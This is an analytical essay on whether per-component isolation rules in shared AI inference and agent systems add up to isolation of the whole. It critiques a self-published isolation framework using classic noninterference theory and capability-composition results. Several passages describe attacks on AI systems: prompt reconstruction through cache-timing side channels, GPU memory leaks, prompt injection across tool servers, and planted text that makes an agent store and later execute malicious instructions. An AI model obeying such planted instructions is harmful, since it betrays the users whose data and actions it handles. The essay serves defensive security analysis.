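# When isolation rules for the parts of an AI system add up to isolation of the whole

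## The question: from rules for each part to a guarantee for the whole

In a computer system that serves many customers at once, isolation means that no customer can learn about another's work or alter it. AI services make this hard because the hardware is so expensive that providers put many customers on the same machines. Engineers can check isolation part by part, with one rule for the graphics processor (GPU), another for the software that runs the model and a third for the application on top. These parts may well belong to different companies. It is not obvious whether the whole system is isolated when each part follows its own rule.

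A principal is any party whose data must be kept separate from everyone else's. It can be a single user, an organisation or a tenant (a customer who rents a share of a common service).

### What principals share

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it uses the whole conversation so far to produce each new token. To avoid repeating that work, it keeps a key-value (KV) cache, which holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each past token in each of the model's layers. An attacker can recover parts of the conversation by reading the cache and corrupt the answer by altering it.

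Fields (2026), in *The Stateful Isolation Law*, a self-published framework for isolation in AI services, puts the cache at about 16 GB for one long session with a model of 70 billion parameters. With his figures, his own formula gives 2 × 80 layers × 64 heads × 128 numbers per head × 131,072 tokens × 2 bytes, or about 344 GB. The error doesn't affect his point that memory is scarce and providers want to share it, but it is a reason to recheck his other arithmetic.

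Fields describes several forms of this sharing. In continuous batching, the GPU works on requests from many principals together, and new requests join as old ones finish. He says this raises hardware use from around 30% to 90% or more. PagedAttention, the memory manager of the serving software vLLM, divides the cache into blocks, and when two prompts start with the same text, both can point to the same physical block. Prefix caching keeps these blocks for later requests, including those of a different principal. This saves work but also affects response time, since the first token arrives 10 to 200 milliseconds sooner when the start of a prompt is already in the cache. In an attack called PROMPTPEEK, the attacker uses this difference to reconstruct a stranger's prompt, guessing it token by token and watching for fast answers. Fields reports 99% accuracy for the reconstruction.

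GPU memory is also shared. The security firm Trail of Bits found that some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs do not clear their fast on-chip memory between programs, so the next program can read what the last one left there. Fields puts the leak at roughly 181 MB per query and notes that NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs passed the same test. He takes these figures from the attack papers he cites, not from his own experiments.

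Higher up in the system, the parts share text. A model's context window, which is everything it can read at once, holds the user's request, the operator's instructions, retrieved documents and the output of tools in a single sequence of tokens. An agent, a model that acts by calling tools, may also keep a memory that outlasts the session. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on this upper part, covering literature up to June 2026. They sort the attacks by five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution (where a decision turns into a real action), agent and agent, and the system and its environment. Each boundary has a contract that fixes how much trust, authority, capability and state may pass. Content that crosses a boundary violates isolation only when it exceeds the contract, for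 example when an agent treats a web page as an instruction rather than an observation.

All five boundaries lie around the agent rather than the KV cache, the batch or the GPU's memory. Fields's proposal is worth testing because it tries to cover both the upper and lower halves of the stack in one scheme.

### The terms, in one small example

Suppose tenants A and B rent the same model service. A runs an agent on it, and the agent searches the web through a tool that B's software also uses. A component is a part that someone can assess separately. The two that matter here are the inference engine (the software and hardware that run the model) and the agent together with its search tool.

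Leakage is the largest change that B can make to the probability of anything A might observe. Suppose the engine's leakage is 0.02, so B can change the probability of anything in the engine's output by at most two percentage points. The search tool retains some of B's queries, which adds another 0.02 regardless of what the agent has received from the model. Each of these numbers is a local leakage, ε, which is the leakage a component adds to whatever it receives. A clause is one isolation rule with its own measure and threshold, checked at one component or channel. If the clause for each component allows at most 0.02, both components pass.

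The agent also receives the engine's leakage and passes some of it on. The factor by which it multiplies what arrives is its gain, γ. For this measure the total that reaches A is at most

ε(agent) + γ(agent) × ε(engine).

An agent that relays the model's wording has a gain of 1, so the bound is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. An agent that reacts only to coarse features of the answer might have a gain of 0.5, which lowers the bound to 0.03. Suppose the provider has given A and B a system-level guarantee, a limit of 0.03 on everything either can learn about or change in the other's results through the whole system. The system meets this guarantee with the second agent. With the first, the fact that both parts pass at 0.02 isn't enough to show that it does.

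Whether a gain can exceed 1 depends on the measure. With this measure it cannot, because an agent with no other access to B cannot make B's traces easier to detect than they were when they reached it. A gain can exceed 1 under some other measures, such as the numerical distance between two sets of cached values.

The local numbers may also fail to hold in the composed system, since an engineer may have measured the agent on a test bench with nothing else attached. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on changes to AI agents, proves that unless some condition links the two settings, a part with the same test record could behave in any way once connected. The paper uses the condition that, in every state the test covered, the part behaves in the composition as it did alone. Only its behaviour in states the test never reached then remains unknown, and the uncertainty about any outcome is at most the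 probability of reaching one of those states. If A's agent reaches such a state in 5% of live runs, and its behaviour there depends on B, that alone could exceed the limit of 0.03, even if the engine contributes nothing.

### Secrets and influence

A flow from B to A breaches B's confidentiality if A learns something about B, and the integrity of A's results if B changes them. PROMPTPEEK breaches confidentiality, because the attacker obtains the victim's prompt while the attacker's own answers are undamaged. What Fields calls ghost tokens can breach integrity. These are cache entries left over from an earlier session that the model takes into account in a later one, so a stranger's words affect the answer.

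Since the direction of flow is the same, Fields measures both with one number. He compares the distribution of A's outputs with B present to the distribution without B, using a family of measures called Rényi divergences. Using one number seems reasonable up to a point, but it can be a poor guide to the amount of harm. A single bit of influence may decide whether A's agent sends a payment, which is terrible for A but nearly useless to a spy. An attacker who steals information through timing may also see no change in the text he gets back. A measure based only on text would then be zero, so response times have to count among the things A observes.

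### How the parts combine

In sequential composition, the output of one component becomes the input of the next, as when a model call feeds an agent, the agent calls a tool, and the tool's result goes into another model call. Leakage travels down the chain with the content. In parallel composition, many principals use one component at the same time, for example in a batch, and leakage passes between requests that should be unrelated. Cross-layer composition stacks hardware, inference engine and application, and a fault in a lower layer can affect everything built on it. Feedback occurs when an output returns as an input. Fields cites a demonstration by Palo Alto Networks's Unit 42 in which text planted by an attacker led an Amazon Bedrock agent to store malicious instructions in its memory and carry them out in later sessions. Leakage can go around such a loop more than once, so the number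 of components no longer limits how many times it is passed on.

### The proposal and its standing

Fields's February 2026 document offers a general measure of "contamination" (his word for leakage), six clauses, a theorem on when the clauses add up to a guarantee for the whole, and three lemmas for the sequential, parallel and cross-layer cases. It defines four tiers of compliance, from Tier 0, which he calls non-compliant, to Tier 3, where leakage must be zero.

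The public version contains the definitions and the statements of the theorems. Fields withholds the proofs, the thresholds and the numerical gains for each layer, and offers them under a commercial licence from what he calls the Auburn Patent Family. He also places the major cloud providers at Tier 0 for most of their offerings, and sells the specification they would need to reach a higher tier. This doesn't make the theorem false, but readers have to check the statements themselves, which they can do by looking for counterexamples without seeing the proofs.

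The landing page of *The Stateful Isolation Law* gives a DOI at Figshare, a repository where researchers post their own files. The DOI establishes a date but doesn't show that anyone reviewed the paper. Fields Research, the author's index of his work, describes it as independent research, all produced in 2026 and most of it developed with AI systems. The same index lists a conditional proof of the ABC conjecture, a method for predicting seismic ruptures and six thousand trading laws with positive returns "in every regime". Producing such a wide range of work in one year doesn't disprove any particular theorem, but it gives readers little reason to trust proofs that are withheld.

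Searches by title, DOI and the Auburn name found nothing about the law by anyone other than Fields. Fields's own *CRSA-1* (2026) extends the composition lemmas to systems of several models, and his *AGS-1* (2026) places the law in a planned stack of 45 documents. The later registry uses "AI-1" for the whole law and "AI-2" for an unrelated rule about training gradients, whereas in the law itself AI-1 to AI-6 are the six clauses below.

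In the table, attention is the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens against each other. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In federated training, several organisations train one model together by exchanging updates, called gradients, instead of their data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one party's data can affect what others see.

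| Clause | Surface | Measure | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | Drift in the KV cache | Size of the difference between cached and freshly computed keys and values, with a separate norm for each | Threshold per layer and per norm |
| AI-2 | Cross-talk in attention | Mutual information between A's attention weights and B's cached state | Threshold per tier |
| AI-3 | Timing | Change in A's expected time per token because of B | Threshold derived from a target for the channel's capacity |
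| AI-4 | An agent's choice of tools | Whether the sequence of tools stays the same when neutral placeholders replace all untrusted content | Exact: no change allowed |
| AI-5 | Hardware memory | Probability of reading non-zero data from a freed region | Exactly zero |
| AI-6 | Gradients in federated training | Mutual information between a participant's data and the shared update, or differential privacy | Threshold per tier |

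The clauses differ in what they test. Rounding errors alone can push a cache past the AI-1 threshold on a machine with only one user, so a cache can fail AI-1 without a second principal. AI-4 protects the choice and order of the agent's tool calls but lets untrusted content influence their arguments. If an agent was already going to send an e-mail, it still passes AI-4 when a poisoned web page supplies the address.

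### All clauses met, and still no isolation

Fields says that a system can satisfy every clause and still fail. In his illustration, which has no numbers, cache drift, attention and timing each stay within bounds, but together they produce a correlated signal that exceeds the system's limit. As evidence, he cites a finding that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, raised the success of prompt-injection attacks (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) by 23 to 41%. The increase occurred because one tool server's response influenced calls to another. This shows that one tool can influence another, but Fields does not indicate that anyone checked the individual calls against a clause, so the finding does not show that the parts passed while the whole failed.

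Jing and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents. They argue that serious failures often cross several boundaries, so robustness at one interface does not guarantee the safety of the system. They list compositional defence as an open problem.

A system can also fail because no clause covers the part that went wrong. Fields lists a September 2025 incident in which Google's Vertex AI delivered responses meant for one organisation to another, and he reports that the cause was an error in a proxy, the software that routes traffic. He files the incident under AI-1 and AI-2, but neither clause covers proxies. A system could meet all six clauses and still send A's answer to B. A theorem about how the existing clauses combine would not close this gap.

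That leaves three possible answers to the question of when local isolation implies isolation of the whole: never, always, and under stated conditions. Fields gives the third, and his main condition, borrowed from control theory, is that leakage must shrink each time it goes round a loop. If the answer were "never", component tests would be no help, and an auditor would have to examine every system whole, and again after each change. If it were "always", checking the parts would be enough. The example of A and B rules out the easy version of "always", because two passes at 0.02 do not guarantee 0.03. It does not rule out the strict version, in which every clause requires a leakage of exactly zero.

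## Why even perfect local isolation can fail in combination

Isolation can fail in combination even when every part meets the strict version of "always", although one might expect zeros to add up to zero. Computer scientists tested this idea in the 1980s on military systems, where people with high and low security clearances shared a machine. They asked whether anything the high user did could affect what the low user saw. Below, B is the high user, whose activity is secret, and A is the low user, who watches.

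### What "nothing gets through" can mean

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the classic definition, noninterference. They consider a machine that takes commands from its users one at a time and shows each user some output. Take any sequence of commands w and strike out all of B's. B does not interfere with A if A sees the same thing either way:

output to A after w = output to A after (w without B's commands), for every w.

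For example, if a file did not exist at the start, and B's commands for creating and editing it don't interfere with A, the machine's output to A must still show that the file does not exist. Fields's clause AI-4 has the same form, with untrusted content in place of B's commands.

Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, so the same commands always give the same output. If B does not interfere with A in a deterministic component, A's outputs from it depend only on A's inputs. An engineer can connect any number of these components, even in a loop, and A's results will still depend only on A's inputs, as long as no connection carries B's outputs into A's inputs.

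AI models usually sample their tokens at random, and a server's behaviour depends on when requests happen to arrive, so a definition of isolation for AI services has to say what counts as "the same" output. Nondeducibility is a weak definition, which requires only that A cannot rule out any of B's possible secrets, whatever A sees. *Noninterference and nondeducability*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, writes A's observation as Y = f(X, Z), where X is the secret and Z is everything else, including chance. Under this definition, no information flows if, for every observation Y₀ that can occur and every secret X₀, some Z₀ gives f(X₀, Z₀) = Y₀.

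The same slides show how weak this definition is. B writes letters into a file and A asks for the n-th letter. The system returns the right letter with 99.9% probability and a random one otherwise. A can never be certain of any letter, so the system meets the definition, even though A reads nearly the whole file correctly. Definitions that cover only what is possible, not how likely it is, are called "possibilistic". Zero leakage is stricter because it also rules out any change in the probabilities, but even that is not enough, as the next example shows.

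### Two harmless bits

Let s be a secret bit held by B, and let r be a bit chosen by a fair coin toss. The exclusive-or of two bits, written ⊕, is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. One component shows A the bit r, and another shows A the bit s ⊕ r.

| Secret s | Coin r | Masked bit s ⊕ r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coin and the masked bit are each 1 half the time, whatever the secret is, so each output alone has zero leakage. But A has both and can recover the secret by XORing them, since r ⊕ (s ⊕ r) = s. The two bits differ with probability 0 when s is 0 and probability 1 when s is 1, so the leakage of the pair is 1, the maximum possible.

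This is the one-time pad, the simplest form of encryption, with r as the key and s ⊕ r as the ciphertext. A can recover s because it gets the key from one component and the ciphertext from the other. If the two components had tossed separate coins, A would have learned nothing about s. The test of the masked bit was correct as long as r stayed hidden, but checking that component alone could not show whether it would. To catch the problem, a rule has to limit what one output reveals to someone who already has the other.

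A purely local repair is also possible, which is to treat the coin as fixed and require that, for each value of r, A's output doesn't change with B's secret. The masked bit fails this test because it equals s when r is 0. Components that pass can be combined as safely as deterministic ones, even if they share coins, provided B has no influence on the coins. For a language model, this means fixing the random seed and requiring A's tokens to be identical with and without B. The drawback is that the rule excludes encryption, since no component could show A a ciphertext of B's data, however good the cipher.

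### When B can react

Wittbold and Johnson (1990), in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems*, moved the problem to systems that B uses interactively. The exclusive-or example then runs as follows:

1. The component tosses a coin r and shows it to B.
2. B sends back a bit h.
3. The component shows A the bit h ⊕ r.

Suppose an engineer tests this with a prepared list of inputs. A's bit is a fair coin toss whether h is 0 or 1, so the measured leakage is zero. But B can pass a message bit m to A by waiting for r and then sending h = m ⊕ r. A receives (m ⊕ r) ⊕ r = m, so the channel carries one bit per round without errors.

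A still doesn't know h, because h is m masked by a coin that A never saw. Nondeducibility of B's inputs therefore holds even while A is reading B's messages. But A does learn how B chose the inputs, so Wittbold and Johnson's definition protects B's strategy, the rule by which B picks each input from what B has seen so far. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* (Halpern and Petride, 2018) states this as a requirement that whatever A sees must be possible under every strategy open to B. The component fails this requirement. If B's strategy is always to send h = r, A sees only zeros, so if A sees a single 1, it can rule that strategy out.

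Users' strategies matter only because the system involves chance. Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, show that for deterministic programs a prepared stream of inputs is a good enough model of the user. Chance also makes leakage harder to measure. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, shows that the usual model, a simple noisy channel from secret to observer, is invalid once secrets and observations influence each other, and replaces it with a channel that has memory and feedback.

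A second component can take the place of the person B. It receives m and r, returns m ⊕ r and shows A nothing, so it passes any isolation test. The masking component also passes the test with prepared inputs. But when the two are connected in a loop, A receives m. An agent that reads a model's answer and then writes the next prompt reacts in the same way, so an engineer who tests the inference engine with a fixed list of prompts could miss this kind of leak.

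### The relays that never empty

Ordinary components can also fail in combination, even when none is designed to defeat the mask. According to *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties* (McLean, 1996), Daryl McCullough raised the problem in 1987. He continued with it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988). His counterexample is easiest to follow as retold in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* (McLean, 1994).

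A system has two relays, front and back, that each receive B's messages and pass them on after a delay. When a "cancel" command from A arrives, a relay holding none of B's messages may either report "nothing to cancel" to A or stay silent. Each relay on its own keeps A from learning whether B has sent any messages, because A can get a report after the relay has passed B's messages on, and can get no report even if B sent none.

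When the two relays are connected, the front relay passes B's messages to the back relay, which returns them to the front. The front relay also forwards A's cancel command. A single message from B then circulates forever. If transfers take no time, one of the relays is holding the message whenever the cancel command arrives, so they can't both report. If A receives two reports, A knows that B sent nothing.

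McLean introduces probabilities. Suppose an empty relay reports half the time. Suppose also that a relay on its own works so much faster than B that it is always empty before the cancel arrives. Each relay then reports half the time whatever B does, so its leakage is zero in the strict sense. When the relays are in the loop and chance decides which one holds the message, A sees the following.

| A receives | B sent nothing | B sent a message |
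|---|---|---|
| No report | 25% | 50% |
| A report from the front relay only | 25% | 25% |
| A report from the back relay only | 25% | 25% |
| Both reports | 25% | 0% |

B can change the probability of "both reports" by 25 percentage points, so two components with leakage 0 form a system with leakage 0.25. McLean gives the capacity of this channel as about 0.17 bits per use, though his probabilities imply 0.161.

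The test-bench result depended on the relay being faster than whatever fed it. In the loop, the other relay feeds it and is just as fast, so the result rises from zero to a quarter. *agent-risk* describes this gap between a component's test record and its behaviour once connected.

### What repairs composition, and what it costs

McLean's framework can show which definitions still hold when components are combined. He represents a system as the set of all its possible runs, where each run is a full record of inputs and outputs. A security property requires that if certain runs are possible, a certain mixture of them is possible too. The table lists four such properties and whether a system has each one when both of its components do.

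| Property | What must also be a possible run | In a chain | In a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | A's whole record from one run, with B's whole record from another | Survives | Survives |
| Generalised noninterference | A's whole record from one run, with B's inputs from another (B's outputs may change) | Survives | Not in general |
| Noninference | Any run with all of B's inputs and outputs removed | Survives | Survives |
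| Generalised noninference | Any run with B's inputs removed (B's outputs may change) | Survives | Not in general |

All four also survive when components are simply placed side by side. This is consistent with the exclusive-or example, even though that example had no loop and no visible connection. McLean assumes that any run of one component can occur alongside any run of the other, and a shared coin breaks that assumption because r can't be 0 in one component and 1 in the other. Components that share hidden state are connected even if no message passes between them, and principals on the same GPU share a good deal of hidden state.

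Loops can break generalised noninterference because it lets a component compensate for a change in B's inputs by changing B's outputs. In a chain, this does no harm because the next component accepts the changed outputs and makes its own adjustments. In a loop, the adjusted outputs come back as inputs, which may require another adjustment, and so on. McLean shows that one can sometimes keep the two components' records consistent up to any chosen moment without ever finding a pair that stays consistent forever. The relays are an example of this. Separability and noninference still hold in loops because they fix both B's inputs and outputs, leaving nothing to adjust.

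Each of the surviving properties has a drawback. Separability excludes every system in which A can affect B, such as McLean's example of a system that records A's actions in an audit file and sends the file to B. Two tenants of a cloud service should not affect each other anyway, but separability also excludes any queue in which one tenant's request delays another's. Halpern and Petride call it unrealistic to expect real systems to be separable, and that seems right for shared GPUs.

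Noninference excludes systems that produce output for B without being asked. A service that sends B an hourly report fails noninference, because a run without the report can't happen. Noninference is also too weak. It requires that B's activity can be removed without A noticing, but not that it can be added. The connected relays satisfy it, since everything A might see when B is active is also possible when B is idle. But if A sees two reports, it can still infer that B was idle.

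McCullough's own repair was restrictiveness, which *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes as a property that limits what users can infer and that a system inherits when all its components have it. Roughly, what A can see must remain possible even if a message from B arrives immediately before A's command, leaving the component no time to process the message. A relay fails this test on its own, because a message that arrives just before the cancel makes the report impossible. Testing each relay therefore reveals the fault before anyone connects them. Restrictiveness also rules out any component that truthfully tells A whether B's work is pending, such as an AI service that shows the length of a shared queue. McLean considers separability equally secure and simpler, for systems that can tolerate its constraints.

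A weaker property can also survive a loop in particular cases. McLean's theorem for loops requires the engineer to show that, whenever one component's runs are mixed, the other component has a run that fits. In his example, a component echoes A's input back to A and gives B random output, and two copies of it in a loop keep generalised noninterference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and give a way of connecting components that preserves it with feedback. McLean's method excludes fewer systems, but it requires the engineer to know how both components work inside, which checking parts separately was meant to make unnecessary.

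A later change to the software can also break any of these properties. A specification may let a server handle requests in any order, which reveals nothing. A programmer then picks one order, and if the choice depends on B's load, A can learn about B even though the specification allows every run. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with a public bit, a secret bit and an output that must equal the public bit. A component whose only runs are "all three bits are 0" and "all three bits are 1" follows this rule every time, but its output also always equals the secret bit. An auditor who reads the logs one run at a time will find nothing wrong, because noninterference is a relation between runs.

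### Permissions that are harmless apart

Goguen and Meseguer deliberately left out of their theory a problem they call aggregation, in which a user infers something forbidden from pieces of information that are each allowed. Actions can combine in the same way. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything out of the company, and another can send e-mail but can't see the records. Together they can leak the records, though neither can do so alone. A limit on gains would not help, because no leakage has grown on its way through the system.

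Spera (2026) proves this formally in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Spera describes a system by a set of capabilities and a list of rules for which capabilities together produce another. The closure of an agent's capabilities is those capabilities plus everything that can be produced by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

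The proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, under which u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe because the rule requires both. The agents' combined set {u₁, u₂} is unsafe because its closure, {u₁, u₂, f}, includes f. This could not happen if every rule had a single condition, because at least one of the agents could then reach alone any capability they could reach together.

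The theorem is correct, and Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians knew the effect, and security engineers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. But Spera goes too far in concluding that an architecture which validates components individually and then composes them has no formal guarantee of safety, however careful the design. That is true when the local rule is only that no component can reach anything forbidden by itself, but some other local rules do guarantee safety. If designers choose one safe set of capabilities in advance, such as everything except outgoing e-mail, and require each component to stay within it, then any combination of components also stays within it and is safe. Like separability, this rule also excludes some safe systems, since it bans the mailing agent even where there are no customer records.

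The theorem also assumes that connecting two agents pools everything they can do, but real agents may have only a narrow connection. If the reading agent can pass only "yes" or "no" to the mailing agent, the records themselves stay where they are. Making the transfer of records a third condition of the rule expresses this in Spera's model and shows that the boundary between agents can keep a system safe. Capabilities are also all-or-nothing and permanent in the model, so the model can't describe a permission that expires before the other agent needs it.

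The result also doesn't count against systems whose joint permissions someone checks. By another theorem in the same paper, a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. A more direct check is to pool the capabilities, compute the closure once and look for anything forbidden. With Spera's algorithm, the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the rule list, so an operator could repeat it whenever an agent gains a tool.

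Some of the paper's other claims are wrong. One is a theorem that the gain from adding capabilities always diminishes as the set grows. The three-capability example refutes it, because u₁ alone adds one capability to an empty set, u₂ alone adds one, and both together add three. Another is a theorem that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no efficient solution is known. But one can decide it quickly by computing the closure of the set, and then the closure again with each member left out in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets may still take very long, since there can be exponentially many. Neither error affects the main theorem or the direct check. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and according to the paper, a provisional patent covers its methods.

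The evidence on real agents is suggestive but limited. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities jointly (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Results for two more benchmarks were still pending. The figures show that joint dependencies are common, but they don't measure how often these lead to something forbidden. Spera does not claim that any real incident happened this way.

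The hard part in practice is probably getting a complete list of rules. Spera extracts joint dependencies from records of past runs and leaves open how many runs it takes to find them all. A combination that no agent has yet tried will be missing from the records, so the closure check will pass a dangerous set of permissions. An attacker who can add a tool to a live session can also create a new dependency after the check. Spera's framework can quickly test any single added rule, but only if the operator knows about it.

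## Putting different isolation rules on one scale

The leakages of the inference engine and the agent were easy to add because both were changes in probability. Fields's six clauses can't be added directly because they use different measures, including milliseconds of delay, bits of information and a yes-or-no test on the choice of tools. To work out what the clauses imply together, an engineer must first convert each into a limit on the same quantity. The natural choice is how much B can change the probability distribution of everything A observes.

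### Measuring a change in what A sees

Suppose a component holds a secret bit of B's and shows A a copy that is right 75% of the time. A sees a 1 with probability 0.75 if the secret is 1, and with probability 0.25 if the secret is 0. Call the distributions of what A sees in these two cases P and Q. Switching the secret changes the probability of anything A might see by at most 0.5, and the probability of seeing a 1 changes by exactly that much. This maximum is the leakage from the earlier examples, usually called the total variation distance between P and Q.

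Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence A gets on average. It takes the logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for each outcome x and averages over the outcomes that P produces:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

A 1 is three times as likely under P as under Q, and a 0 is a third as likely, so the divergence is 0.75 ln 3 − 0.25 ln 3, or 0.55. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

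Mutual information is the KL divergence between what A sees for a particular secret and what A sees overall, averaged over B's possible secrets. If both values of the bit are equally likely, A sees a 1 half the time overall, and the mutual information is 0.13 nats. A perfect copy would give 0.69 nats, or one bit. The result depends on how likely each secret is, so calculating it requires assumptions about B's data.

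Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, α. For α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

A higher order α gives more weight to outcomes where the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is largest, and the divergence never falls as α rises. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at α = ∞ it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) defines the divergence as infinite if an outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q.

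A system is ε-differentially private if, for any two adjacent inputs, no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. Adjacent inputs usually differ in one person's contribution. This ε limits the logarithm of a probability ratio, whereas the local leakage ε in the first example was a change in probability. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that the definition is equivalent to D_∞ being at most ε for every adjacent pair, in both directions. The noisy bit meets it with ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

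| Measure | Noisy bit (own calculation) | What the number reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.50 | Largest change in any probability |
| Mutual information | 0.13 nats | Average over B's secrets and A's observations |
| KL divergence | 0.55 nats | Average over A's observations for one secret |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.85 nats | Average that favours the more revealing outcomes |
| Rényi divergence, order ∞ | 1.10 nats | The single most revealing outcome |

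The same limit can allow a proportionally larger change in the probability of a rare event than of a common one. Mironov calculates that with a limit of 0.1 nats at order 10, an event's probability can move from 0.5 only to between 0.419 and 0.586, but an event with a probability of one in a million can become more than four times as likely. So if the outcome that matters is rare, such as an unauthorised payment, an engineer has to know how rare it is to interpret the limit.

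### One formula for all leakage

Fields builds his "contamination functional" from Rényi divergence:

C_α(A, B, S) = D_α( P(O_A | S, I_A, I_B) ‖ P(O_A | S, I_A) ).

Here O_A is A's output, I_A and I_B are the two principals' inputs, and S is the state of the system. He claims that the functional reduces to mutual information, his measure for Tier 1, at α = 1 and to differential privacy, his measure for Tier 2, at α = ∞. He also claims that a value of zero gives Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, which is Tier 3. Simple calculations show that all three claims need qualifications.

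The second distribution in the formula is ambiguous. In probability notation, leaving out I_B means averaging over whatever B might have sent, but Fields's prose describes the case where B is absent. The claim about mutual information holds under the first reading if the functional is also averaged over B's inputs. Under the second reading, the averaged functional is at least as large as the mutual information, so an upper limit on it is also an upper limit on the mutual information.

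The claim about differential privacy fails if the second distribution is the average over B's possible inputs. Suppose A sees a perfect copy of B's bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A sees a 1 half the time, so fixing B's bit at most doubles the probability of any output. The functional is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, even at α = ∞. Differential privacy instead compares the output distributions for the two values of the bit, and the divergence between them is infinite.

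Taking B as absent gets closer, but the functional limits only how much B can raise an output's probability, not how much B can lower it. In McLean's loop of two relays, a message from B doubles the probability of "no report", so the functional at α = ∞ is again 0.69 nats. The message also makes "both reports" impossible, so the divergence in the other direction is infinite. Limiting the divergence in both directions would fix this. It would also guarantee that the output distributions for any two of B's inputs are within twice the limit of each other.

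At α = 1, the averaging can hide a serious leak. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain diagnosis, and A can always tell whether B's patient has it. Patients with the diagnosis then have no protection, yet the mutual information is only about 0.008 nats, which is below the 0.01 nats that Fields uses as a system limit in a worked example.

For noninterference, α = ∞ isn't needed, because a divergence of zero at any positive order means that the two distributions are identical. But both distributions assume the same state S. If B has left ghost tokens in the cache, they are part of S and affect both distributions equally, so the functional can be zero while B's words change A's answer. The functional can also be zero in the coin-masking channel from Wittbold and Johnson's work, where B waits for the coin before choosing an input, because the formula holds B's input fixed.

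In *CRSA-1*, Fields restates the functional and removes the problem with the state. The new version compares A's output after B's computation with what A's output would have been without that computation, and takes the worst case over B's inputs. But it measures the difference by "total variation or KL divergence" without choosing between them. Fields also says that the total contamination is at most the sum of the contamination through five channels: shared weights, the KV cache, GPU memory, the system prompt and batching. The exclusive-or example contradicts this if the coin travels through one channel and the masked bit through another, and an auditor measures each channel alone.

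Fields also says that Tier 2 compliance implies Tier 1 compliance, because the divergence never falls as α rises. That follows only if the Tier 2 limit is no higher than the Tier 1 limit, and he does not disclose either limit. Suppose Tier 2 allowed 1.2 nats and Tier 1 allowed 0.5. The noisy bit's divergence from one secret to the other is 1.10 nats under Tier 2 and 0.55 under Tier 1, so it would pass Tier 2 but fail Tier 1.

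Mironov's conversion to the relaxed form of differential privacy, which allows an extra probability δ on top of the factor e^ε, also doesn't work at Tier 1. He proves that a Rényi limit of ε gives this form with ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) in place of ε, but only for α above 1. At Tier 1, α = 1, so the formula divides by zero. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, can be used instead. It bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. Under this bound, a limit of 0.01 nats still allows B to change a probability by up to about seven percentage points, more than twice the limit of 0.03 in the example of A and B.

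### Converting the six clauses

For AI-1, the clause on cache drift, a conversion would have to follow a numerical error through the whole model. The last step is easy. The model scores each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If drift in the cache changes every score by at most η, each probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2η) under ordinary sampling, so the divergence at α = ∞ is at most 2η. The link from drift to η is missing. Fields gives the first part of it for a single layer, where an error Δk in a key changes an attention score by q·Δk/√d, with q the query vector and d its length, and errors in the values enter the layer's output in proportion to their attention weights. But a large model has dozens of layers, and he lists the amplification through them among the licensed material.

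No limit on drift helps much if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 5.000 and 5.001. An error that adds 0.002 to the first score swaps them, and the divergence jumps from zero to infinity. Zero drift doesn't establish isolation either. A cached prefix can match a fresh computation exactly, but A can still tell from the fast response that someone has used the same text.

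AI-2 limits the mutual information between A's attention weights and B's cached state. Fields argues that A's output can reveal no more about B than the weights do, because processing the weights cannot add information about B. This assumes that B's data can reach the output only through the weights. Suppose that in the last layer A's attention always puts 10% of its weight on a leftover slot in B's cache. Because the weight never changes, its mutual information with B's cached state is zero. The layer's output still contains 10% of B's value vector. Fields's own formula for errors in the values includes this direct path from B's values to A's output.

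If an auditor measured A's whole output instead, Pinsker's inequality would convert the result into an average change in probability, though an average can still miss the patient with the rare diagnosis. The monitoring method in the public document, which plants test data as a "canary" principal and checks for correlation, is weaker. Correlation can be zero even when A's weights depend on B, for example if the weights rise equally for very high and very low values. Fields wants a measure that works without access to the model's internal state, but cached keys and attention weights are internal state.

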